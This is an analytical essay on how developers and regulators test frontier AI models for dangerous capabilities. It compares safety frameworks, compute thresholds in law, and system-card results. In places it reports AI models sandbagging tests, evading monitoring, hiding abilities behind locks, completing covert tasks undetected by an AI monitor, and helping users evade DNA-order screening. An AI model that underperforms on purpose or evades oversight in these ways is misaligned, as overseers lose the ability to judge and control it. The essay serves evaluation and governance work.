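A less conspicuous trick would be to train a model to give 10% of its probability at every step to a meaningless symbol that never occurs in real text. Every correct token would keep only 90% of its former probability, which adds −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, to the loss. A model with a loss of 0.70 would then measure 0.805. The developer could block the symbol when using the model, without making the model less capable. An auditor with full access to the output probabilities would notice this quickly, but Kaplan warns that ordinary choices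 about training and the test format can also change the measured loss, and those are harder to police.

Davidmanheim thinks that loss is still harder to game than most alternatives, except by deliberate sabotage. That seems right for a company acting in good faith. Even then, a rule would have to specify when to measure the loss. A base model may go through midtraining on code or records of agents at work, which could considerably change its loss on code.

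### Kaplan's alternative

Instead of a single number, Kaplan proposes measuring a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also offers to share data with OpenAI and others. His list overlaps with an earlier proposal in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures.

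These measures are closer to the harms that limits are meant to prevent, and they reflect gains from reinforcement learning. But they also bring back the problem of elicitation, because a capability index depends on prompts, tools and token budgets, and a model that can evade monitoring might also be able to deliberately underperform when tested for that ability. Estimates of how much AI speeds up research depend partly on judgement, and the company doing the research has a stake in the result.

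Most of these problems affect loss less, and a developer can measure it during pretraining. If loss fell sharply, the developer would have time to plan more thorough tests and to strengthen its monitoring before post-training. A small fall would not justify skipping those tests, because o3 far outscored GPT-4o at almost the same loss.

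## What safety frameworks and laws require

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out their capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. Leading developers do not use a base model's score as a ceiling in these frameworks. Most use something closer to the maximally elicited variant, with refusals removed and good tools added. They differ on how hard the evaluator must try, how much room to leave for later improvements, and when to test again. Some of the newest frameworks leave these questions open.

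### The version under test

Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests the "deployment candidate model", the one it is considering releasing, and tries to approximate everything that the expected adversary could get out of it. Testers use the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available at the time, and a version that almost never refuses the test questions on safety grounds, which OpenAI may have to train separately. Whether testers fine-tune the model further depends on what access outsiders will have. For example, they would do so if OpenAI planned to release the weights, as it did with gpt-oss.

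A deployment candidate has already been through most of its post-training. If OpenAI forecasts that a model could pose a severe risk before release, it also tests an earlier checkpoint, but it has no general duty to test the base model.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) led to a similar test. Anthropic's testers had to assume that attackers could steal the weights or jailbreak the model (use prompts to get past its refusals), so they tested models without harmlessness training or other safety mechanisms that could hide an ability. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible, which produces roughly a helpful-only model. They also had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolds, expert prompting and more fine-tuning. But the minimum did not include training on the dangerous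 task itself, which was needed to bring out Oak's hidden hacking ability in the auditing game.

Anthropic used pretrained models as an early warning. It planned to track "effective compute" during pretraining, using data relevant to its thresholds, such as code and science. A full round of tests was triggered by a fourfold increase in effective compute, which means the pretrained model had improved as much as it would have with four times the baseline's training compute. If a model still in pretraining became as capable as one that already needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until the security was in place. This seems a sensible use of a base model, because it gives the developer time to act and does not depend on the base model's score being an upper limit on capability.

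The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable models. An appendix on evaluations requires companies that sign the code to give their evaluators the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, if one exists. It also requires developers to minimise the risk of under-elicitation, so a developer could hardly justify a test full of refusals by saying that it had no helpful-only model.

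The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is less specific. The company aims to give the model suitable scaffolds and other additions so that the tests reflect the systems people are likely to build with it, but it sets no minimum for removing refusals or for fine-tuning. Under its February 2025 *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta likewise tests the model with the tools and scaffolds that a particular attacker might use, and also considers how it plans to release the model.

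xAI took a very different approach in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. Its main numerical limit on misuse applies to the system with its safeguards on, which must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries before xAI will deploy it. This measures willingness and says nothing about ability. A highly dangerous model with good filters would pass, while a model too weak to help anyone would fail if it attempted every answer. The limit is useful for checking filters, but it can't show whether a thief with the weights would have a dangerous model.

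### The attacker whom testers must match

Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that its researchers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model even with "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". It also had to judge whether the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible techniques. "Widely accessible" techniques were those a moderately resourced group could use without having confidential information or building large amounts of custom infrastructure. Such a group is probably a weaker attacker than the one OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, which had a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

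The word "extrapolate" allows testers to use fewer resources than the attacker would and estimate what the additional resources would achieve. This is reasonable when scores rise smoothly, as they roughly did with token budgets in AISI's hacking tests, but risky when an ability appears late, as it did with Finke and colleagues' hardened model.

OpenAI bases its assumed adversary on its threat model, a description of who might cause a given harm and how. To reach its High threshold in biology, a model has to give a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. But a novice can use weights that an expert has modified, so the evaluator has to consider the skill of everyone whose work the attacker could use.

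Meta also considers the attacker's money and access to computing power, restricted materials and laboratories. Limits on these resources can make a model look less dangerous. Sometimes that is correct, because a better protocol may not help an attacker much without a laboratory.

The EU code requires elicitation to be at least state of the art and to match the abilities of the attackers relevant to each risk. Testers can adjust the amount of computation, the scaffold and the tools, write better prompts, and fine-tune the model. They must also match the expected conditions of use, including the tools in products the developer plans to build and in known products based on similar models.

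The two standards can require different levels of elicitation. State-of-the-art elicitation is probably well beyond what a lone attacker can manage, but a government programme with unpublished methods might do better than anything in the literature. A developer that has to meet both standards must use state-of-the-art methods even when the attackers it expects are weak, and must also account for attackers who could do better than those methods.

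The code is more specific about resources than most company frameworks. Evaluation teams need relevant qualifications or experience, enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and engineers who can find the software faults and refusals that lower a score. The code gives at least 20 working days as a suitable period for most risks and methods. It does not set the size of the team or the computing budget, so a 20-day evaluation could involve one engineer or a large group of specialists.

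### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, omits the realistic-attacker test and the minimum fine-tuning of version 2.2. It was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says AI is developing too quickly for the company to give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic instead promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and to share what it finds.

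The policy now relies on what Anthropic calls a strong argument. For the lower threshold in chemical and biological weapons, a developer should argue strongly that neither its products nor theft of its weights will make individuals or fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This implies that the version to judge depends on the route to harm. The developer can count filters and monitoring when assessing its products, but when assessing theft it must consider what someone could do with the bare weights, unless security makes theft unlikely enough. At the higher thresholds, it must also consider attackers who modify stolen weights.

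Anthropic's thresholds now include descriptions of the attacker. The lower weapons threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, and the higher one, for novel weapons, concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model crosses the higher threshold if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit. An evaluator could derive an elicitation budget from this description, but Anthropic does not commit to one.

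The threshold for AI research depends partly on events outside any test. One of the two ways to cross it is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which the policy defines as a doubling of the usual rate, plausibly due in large part to automation. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double that rate would bring two such gains, or a factor of 81.

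Observing actual progress avoids some of the problems of elicitation, since Anthropic's own engineers are already trying to get the most out of its models. But the evidence may come late. The policy allows Anthropic to act on an expected doubling, which helps only if the forecast is accurate. The July revision also makes clear that steady overall progress does not cross the threshold, even if it would have been far slower without AI. A model could therefore contribute a great deal to research without triggering this part of the rule.

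Anthropic also separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strong-argument standard is one of the recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It does commit to publishing reports on its models' abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. In those reports, it will discuss whether it has crossed the recommended thresholds and, where relevant, whether it believes it meets the matching standards.

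The change makes assessment harder for anyone outside the company. Readers could ask whether Anthropic had done the minimum fine-tuning under version 2.2, but under version 3.4 they have to judge the whole argument or trust an outside reviewer to do it.

### Room for later gains

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute between the tested model and the danger threshold. If a model's effective compute grew fourfold before the next test, a factor of 1.5 would remain for better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. That would not be much, because most of the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute.

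Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. Version 2.2 still required some headroom but gave no number for it. It had to allow for someone improving a model in the months after testing, either through one of Anthropic's fine-tuning products or after stealing the weights. Testers also had to forecast informally how much scores would rise with more training and elicitation before the next full round of tests.

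OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation result as a lower bound and takes the uncertainty into account, but doesn't say how many points to add to the score. Under a separate provision for sandbagging, if a model may be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI should find an elicitation method that overcomes this or use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored otherwise. This is sensible in principle, but a failed elicitation can't provide an upper bound.

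OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to show how the company complies with legal requirements, adds "appropriate safety margins". It also describes how OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applies this standard to Astra, several weeks before the company concluded that the model had reached the Critical level.

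A "cannot rule out" rule gives a developer a reason to test well, because without positive evidence of safety it should be stuck with the stronger safeguards. If safeguards were required only after positive evidence of danger, poor elicitation would save the developer money. Anthropic had the same rule in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which treated a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show it was well below it. The rule is weakened because the developer decides when it has ruled the danger out.

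Developers that sign the EU code must leave margins for the possibility that a model's abilities improve after the assessment, that the tests under-elicited the model, and that attackers get around the safeguards. The code does not specify how large these margins must be. DeepMind builds its margin into the tests by setting an alert level, which should warn that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. How well this works depends on how accurately DeepMind predicts progress between rounds, including progress in post-training.

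### When to test again

Under version 2.2, Anthropic ran a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. It used calendar time for the second trigger because it had no good way to measure those improvements. This was crude but useful, because it accounted for new scaffolds and prompts, which appear whether or not the developer changes its model.

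The interval was originally three months. Anthropic said this forced teams to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over better methods. That is a fair reason to lengthen the interval, but a longer interval also calls for a larger margin.

Version 3.4 replaces the retest rule with a reporting schedule. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all publicly deployed models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds. A new report doesn't have to include new elicitation on an old model, however, so someone could improve that model's scaffold without Anthropic having to repeat a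 test.

Under OpenAI's framework, the company's own decisions mostly determine when it tests for dangerous capabilities. It tests every frontier model it plans to release and any agent that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only OpenAI uses the agent. Letting customers fine-tune an existing model or releasing its weights can also trigger new testing, since either can make the earlier assessment out of date. Models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in ability. OpenAI also promises to watch for better elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed.

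Measure 7.6 of the EU code covers more of the ways a fixed set of weights can become more capable. A developer must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. Reasons for an update can include further post-training, access to new tools, more inference compute (the computation a model uses while answering), new uses of the model, serious incidents, and advances in evaluation that cast doubt on the earlier tests. If the developer is making the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

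Including inference compute matters because a rule triggered only by new weights would not have covered the large gains that AISI got from bigger token budgets.

Events in 2026 also shifted attention to models still in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August while the company tested its safeguards and gathered evidence of alignment from smaller runs. OpenAI now requires such evidence throughout training and plans to revise its Preparedness Framework accordingly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had already begun.

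This change makes sense because critical capabilities need safeguards during development, so a test on the finished model comes too late. But a test on the base model may miss much of the working ability if reinforcement learning adds it later. The developer of a model near this threshold therefore needs to test it at several points in post-training.

### Which models the laws cover

Lawmakers have to decide which models to regulate before anyone has tested them, and they mostly base the decision on training compute. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement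 learning. Neither stage passes the threshold alone, but the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law covers the model.

New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different definition. A model had to be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power, though some cheaper models distilled from a frontier model also counted. That version also required developers to test whether someone could make a model more dangerous by modifying it, running it with more computing power or combining it with other software, which are all forms of elicitation. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach much more closely and also counts later training towards its threshold.

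The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. According to the Act's explanatory text, this total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, if they are done before deployment to improve the model.

A compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which developers must run evaluations, but a poor way to judge how dangerous a particular model is. Counting post-training compute is clearly right, now that developers spend heavily on reinforcement learning, but the total doesn't measure how much more capable the training made the model. Effective fine-tuning often takes little compute, so a model trained with 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations could receive an extra 1%, become much more capable, and still fall below California's threshold. Better scaffolds and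 larger token budgets can also improve a model's performance without adding any training compute.

California's law counts the compute used in the original training run, so it could be read as covering a company that lightly fine-tunes another developer's very large open model. The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so few small companies would face them. The European Commission's guidelines are clearer. A company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This avoids burdening thousands of minor users, but it also means that removing a model's safeguards would not by itself make someone a provider if it used little compute.

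Neither American law sets a standard for elicitation. In California, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses dangerous capabilities, and it can be fined up to $1 million for breaking it. It must also publish a new report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, and explain how it decides what counts as substantial. Because the law makes a company's promises binding, it gives the company a reason to promise little. A court can more easily tell that a developer has broken a commitment to 1,000 hours of expert elicitation than a commitment to "appropriate" testing.

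### The requirements compared

The table covers the rules in the texts, not what developers do in practice. "Open" means that the text sets no specific requirement.

| Text | Version tested | Safeguards removed? | Fine-tuning | Attacker to match | Margin for later gains | Retest or new report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Model without safety training | Yes | Basic minimum: instructions, tools, fewer refusals | Realistic attacker with moderate resources | Headroom, no number | Fourfold effective compute or six months |
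| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Open; argument covers products and stolen weights | Open | Open | Described in each threshold | Open | Report every 3–6 months, or sooner for significantly greater capability or risk |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Release candidate at its highest settings | Yes, almost no refusals | Depends on access, e.g. if weights are released | Adversary in the threat model | Result is a lower bound, no number | New frontier models and significant changes |
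| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Model with suitable scaffolds | Open | Open | Open; tests reflect likely systems | Alert level, no general number | Regular testing |
| Meta (February 2025) | Version prepared for the planned release | Open | Open | Particular attacker's tools and means | No number | Repeated towards the end of training |
| xAI (August 2025), refusal limit | System with safeguards | No | Open | Open | No number | Before deployment |
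| EU code (2025) | Version with fewest safeguards, if one exists | Yes | Listed among the techniques | Relevant attackers, and at least state of the art | Required, no number | Material changes; six months for the most capable models |
| California and New York | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides | New or substantially modified models |

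### What an outsider could check

Numerical requirements in a safety policy make it possible to identify when a developer has not met them. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its first policy. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that one round of evaluations finished three days late and that the tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Some tests also lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

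The minimum in version 2.2 was also fairly easy to check. An auditor with access to the training records could see whether Anthropic had fine-tuned the test model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. An auditor could also measure OpenAI's near-zero refusal rate, although OpenAI has not defined "negligible", and could compare OpenAI's scaffolds with the best published ones.

"Realistic attacker" is harder to check because two honest people can imagine very different attackers. The phrase becomes useful once the developer describes the attacker's budget, skills, data and access, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. "State of the art" at least refers to something outside the company, so an expert could compare the developer's methods with recent research. But research results don't always agree. Prompting worked better than ordinary fine-tuning on some password-locked models and worse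 in other cases, so a developer could follow one good paper and miss most of a model's ability.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy depends most on the quality of outside review. Reviewers need experience with dangerous-capability evaluations and must understand how those evaluations can mislead, and they publish their opinion of Anthropic's reasoning. But a full review is mandatory only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also request one, but for other reports readers may have only Anthropic's account.

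Vague language about safeguards causes the same problem. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the 2025 version for relating evaluations to safeguards more clearly, but objects that its sections on safeguards generally do not state a level of assurance. It argues that without one, the framework is not much of a commitment. By contrast, anyone with the query set could check whether a model meets xAI's limit of one answer in 20, but the result would not show what the model can do without safeguards.

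### Stated budgets and the case against them

A developer could instead commit to a budget. As a hypothetical example, it might promise 2,000 hours of work by experienced engineers, 1% of the model's training compute, 500 expert demonstrations of each dangerous task, and 50 million tokens per attempt. An outsider could then check the records and compare the budget with a given attacker's resources.

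Anthropic's first policy specified 1% of training compute for elicitation. For a model at California's threshold, that would be 10²⁴ operations, roughly three times what it took to train GPT-3. Even that much compute cannot make up for bad data or careless work. In the experiments with locked models, the quality of the demonstrations often mattered more than their number.

In 2024, Anthropic replaced the 1% rule with a duty to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries. The new rule describes the goal better but is harder to audit. Anthropic said it moved away from fixed methods because new research can make them obsolete, and because tests chosen in advance can miss new risks or be much stricter than the real threshold requires. It also said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

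Another reason to leave the amount of effort open is that the right budget depends on the threat. A hacking test may need millions more tokens, while a biology test may need a few excellent experts. A fixed minimum can also become a target, so a team spends its hours on an unpromising scaffold and then stops. It can waste money on a model far below a threshold, or require too little testing of one just below it.

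These are good arguments against writing one permanent budget into a policy, but much weaker ones against disclosing the budget afterwards. A developer could choose its methods for each model and then publish the hours, computing power and data it used, along with the scores at several levels of effort. If the scores were still rising when the team stopped, reviewers would know that the developer needed either a larger margin or more testing.

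## What developers' test reports show

Most leading developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities, safeguards and known faults. These cards are the main public evidence of how hard a company tried to bring out dangerous abilities. Two surveys from 2025 found large gaps in what companies tested and reported. Anthropic's cards from 2026 give much more detail, and they suggest that the version of a model with the fewest refusals is not always the most capable.

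### Two surveys from 2025

Bowen and colleagues checked whether six developers had tested their models both with and without safety measures. Only OpenAI had clearly done both, for its reasoning model o1.

| Developer and model | Tested without safety measures? | Tested with safety measures? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes, with scores | Yes, with scores |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, on a "low-refusal" version | No |
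| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, without refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen | No | Briefly |
| DeepSeek | No | No |

Anthropic did not define "low-refusal", so readers could not tell how often the model had refused a task rather than tried and failed. Meta publicly described its weapons tests in a single sentence, which reported no meaningful help to malicious users. Meta described some of its hacking tests as "without guardrails", but the models in them kept refusing. Google's omission was serious because the company let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data, which made the refusals easy to remove.

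Bowen and colleagues also ran their own tests on four models. They had no access to versions without safety measures, so they estimated each model's dangerous knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that models almost never refuse. To measure willingness, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and had an AI grader judge whether each model complied.

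| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) sets arbitrary limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance to show how the two results work together. GPT-4o exceeds both limits. o1 exceeds only the knowledge limit, so it might be safe behind a controlled interface if OpenAI kept the weights secure. The other two models exceed neither limit.

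GPT-4o's compliance rate is based on only 39 requests, which gives it a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, but even allowing for that, it is well above the others. Claude's position is less certain because its knowledge score is only 5 points under the limit, and a better prompt might have closed that gap.

The second survey, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, applied a stricter test. Its author, a former OpenAI employee, looked for companies that evaluate task-specific versions of their models. A company makes such a version by training the model to show how far it can go in one dangerous ability, such as designing a new bioweapon. Only OpenAI had committed to doing this, and the author found limited public evidence that it had followed through. (OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss is a clear example of the practice, but that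 was for an open-weight release.)

One commenter, whose team helped start work on dangerous-capability testing in 2022, recalled warning at the time that the tests would be "worse than useless" without fine-tuning. Colleagues agreed that fine-tuning would come eventually. Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model does not yet exist at release, because people keep building better scaffolds. The author accepted this but replied that companies sometimes have specialised versions in house and don't seem to test those either.

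### The versions behind Anthropic's figures

Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model saved during training, then bases its risk judgment on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported results for the final snapshot with safeguards unless it specified otherwise. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, it chose between Mythos and Fable, which has more safeguards, for each test. It also used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for work that refusals would have disrupted. None of the biology, hacking or AI research results it reports for Mythos 5.1 comes from a base model.

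| Test of Mythos 5.1 | Version | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology experts plan an attack with the model's help | Mostly the earlier helpful-only snapshot | Extended reasoning, web search, research tools | Median rating of 2 out of 4 for usefulness |
| Designing RNA sequences from a small dataset | Final | 2 hours of tool use, 1 million tokens, 8 attempts | Above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people |
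| The same, with 8 graded reports by an older model | Final | 24 hours of tool use, 2 million tokens, 8 attempts | Better on every measure than without the reports |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Final | 24 hours of tool use, 2 million tokens, 8 attempts | Better than a standard protein model |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | Final, safeguards off | 300 turns, 5 attempts at each flaw | 11.80 of 16 markers, or 12.61 with reminders to continue |

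(In its summary, Anthropic appears to attribute all the risk results to the final snapshot, which does not match its detailed account of the biology tests.)

The helpful-only snapshot still refused or underperformed on a small share of the biology tasks. Experts who used it reported that some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more, that some doses turned out to be guesses, and that it kept returning to the same design whatever they asked. Anthropic saw similar faults in the final model but suspects they were worse in the helpful-only one, and says this modestly reduces its confidence in the assessment.

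The experts may therefore have judged a weaker model than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic gives no second set of expert ratings for the final model, so the published rating was not chosen as the highest across versions. Developers could address this by removing refusals from a final or nearly final snapshot, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The ratings also depended on who used the model. Two chemistry experts found it as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated it zero. Anthropic's science fellows, who tried to design a new or enhanced agent, said they needed their expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers. A danger threshold may depend on the most skilled user rather than the typical one a median describes. None of the experts gave the top rating, which means the model offers the rare insight of a world-leading specialist. That level matters most for Anthropic's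 higher weapons threshold, which Anthropic concluded the model had not crossed.

In the RNA test, one of the model's eight attempts predicted the sequences' properties better than the best of the 57 people did. Anthropic compares the model's mean score with the human scores, so a single excellent attempt does not count as beating the top person. This is a fair way to compare typical performance, but an attacker who could check the results in a laboratory would keep the best of the eight attempts.

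The model did better with longer budgets and earlier reports, so the basic RNA score was not the most Anthropic could get from it. Anthropic changed the budget and the supporting material together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. It also doesn't give scores for larger budgets, which would show whether the model had stopped improving.

Small differences between scores deserve little weight. After Anthropic updated a test of virology questions with images to support newer models' reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these changes meaningful, and that seems right, since all four scores are more than double the experts' average of 0.221.

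Anthropic's biology account describes tools, prompts and helpful-only training, but no fine-tuning on the dangerous tasks. By the second survey's standard, Anthropic did not test the most capable version of the model. Anthropic reports that better prompting and scaffolding partly fixed the model's faults, but that the shortage of new ideas persisted despite continued effort. Fine-tuning on expert work might have helped with the technical mistakes. A few hundred examples seem less likely to supply the strategic judgement that reviewers found missing, but nobody has reported trying this.

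For AI research, Anthropic relied mostly on its staff's experience of working with the model. It had stopped running its older automated tests because recent models had beaten the highest human scores on many of them. Anthropic expects a model that could fully replace its researchers to score at least 85% on CoBench, the test built from real faults in its systems. It notes that Mythos 5.1 ran somewhat shorter investigations than Opus 5 within the same token budget, which may explain Mythos 5.1's slightly lower score.

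A high score from a helpful-only model does not always change the developer's conclusion. On a test of the ability to run online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy and used simulated people as targets. Those objections are reasonable, but whether the model reaches that tier remains an open question until someone builds a better test.

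### What outside evaluators could test

Bowen and colleagues found that outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards, probably because companies gave them nothing else. Access has since improved. Anthropic now has outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and SecureBio received a "railfree" variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with no biological safeguards. OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full capabilities, while SecureBio kept control of its methods.

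On a virology test, the four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between about 59% and 62%, while experts scored 22%. The variants' scores exclude refused questions, so they measure only how well each variant does when it answers. This would inflate the score of a variant that refused mainly the hardest questions, but the similar scores suggest that it made little difference here. The railfree variant mattered more for long tasks. It scored 69.8% on evading the screening of DNA orders, slightly below the 72.8% scored by GPT-6 Astra's railfree version. It also rebuilt published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and in some cases beat the published results.

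SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated variants on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later. SecureBio had 15 working days, six of them with the updated variants, while the EU code suggests 20 for most evaluations. But four days of testing were enough to show that the early variant rarely refused requests about evading screening. It turned down only 2.1% of them. It sometimes swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping, so a user could have applied the advice to the original sequence.

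METR had access to Mythos 5.1 and its written reasoning for 10 working days. It ran three tests of its own but relied mainly on evidence from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also used a confidential source to judge the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, because its research judgement was still below expert level. METR did not set out to check whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds.

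Outside evidence can also cast doubt on a developer's verdict. In November 2026, shortly before Mythos 5.2's assessment drew public scrutiny, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic nevertheless judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its AI research threshold, which involves a doubling of the usual rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, rejects this decision. He agrees with the company's verdict on biology, but asks what biology score would have changed it.

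The estimate's central value is below 2, so it does not establish that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. But the range extends to 3, so there is no strong assurance that the company was under it. This evidence would have been hard to dismiss under the "cannot rule out" rule in Anthropic's earlier policy.

### Whether later elicitation changed a verdict

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI went from denying that their models had dangerous biological abilities to saying that their most powerful models might have them. Its author had argued at the time that the companies' test results did not support the denials. The later statements may reflect stronger models, so they don't show that the earlier denials were wrong.

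When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could carry out hidden tasks while monitored by an AI, it also retested an older model, Claude Mythos Preview. It optimised the prompts for both models in the same way, but tested Mythos Preview against the monitor used in its original assessment. Mythos Preview succeeded undetected in 15% of attempts. Mythos 5.1, tested against a stronger monitor, succeeded in 22% with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview had been at its release.

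This is good practice, because comparing a newly optimised score with an old one would have exaggerated the difference between the models, but it didn't change the verdict. None of these cases shows better elicitation moving an already assessed model over a threshold. That is only weak evidence that the original tests were thorough, since developers have little reason to repeat a full assessment after releasing a newer model.

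### The reasons for not testing or disclosing more

Because expert time is expensive, Anthropic may skip high-effort work for models that do not advance the frontier. This includes uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. Skipping them makes sense when a company has already tested a clearly stronger model. The comparison was closer for Opus 5, which matched Mythos 5 on automated biology tests and did slightly better on some. Anthropic needed other evidence to conclude that Mythos 5 was stronger.

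Cost is a weaker reason for keeping token budgets small than for skipping fine-tuning on a dangerous task. Even the UK AI Security Institute's 50-million-token hacking attempts were cheap, and a developer pays less to run its own model than a customer does. Fine-tuning costs more, mainly because someone has to write good demonstrations or build a reliable grader.

A company may also see no need for a second argument once one is convincing. If the unprotected model can't do something dangerous, its refusals hardly matter for that release, and if the safeguards are strong enough, the model's exact level of ability may not matter either. Anthropic therefore spends less time assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching safeguards are already in place. Bowen and colleagues argue that a company still needs both results to plan for later models and in case its safeguards fail.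 A company that stops measuring above one threshold may also notice too late that its model is approaching the next.

Release schedules also limit testing. Mythos 5.2 followed Mythos 5.1 after about ten weeks, so a month of outside testing would have taken up much of the interval. Starting earlier would help somewhat. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends emphasizing early testing and forecasting over extra tests just before release, partly because a company's own use of a powerful model already carries risk. But early snapshots may lack abilities that later training adds, and Anthropic's experience with its helpful-only snapshot suggests that they can also have their own faults, so a short final round of testing would still be necessary.

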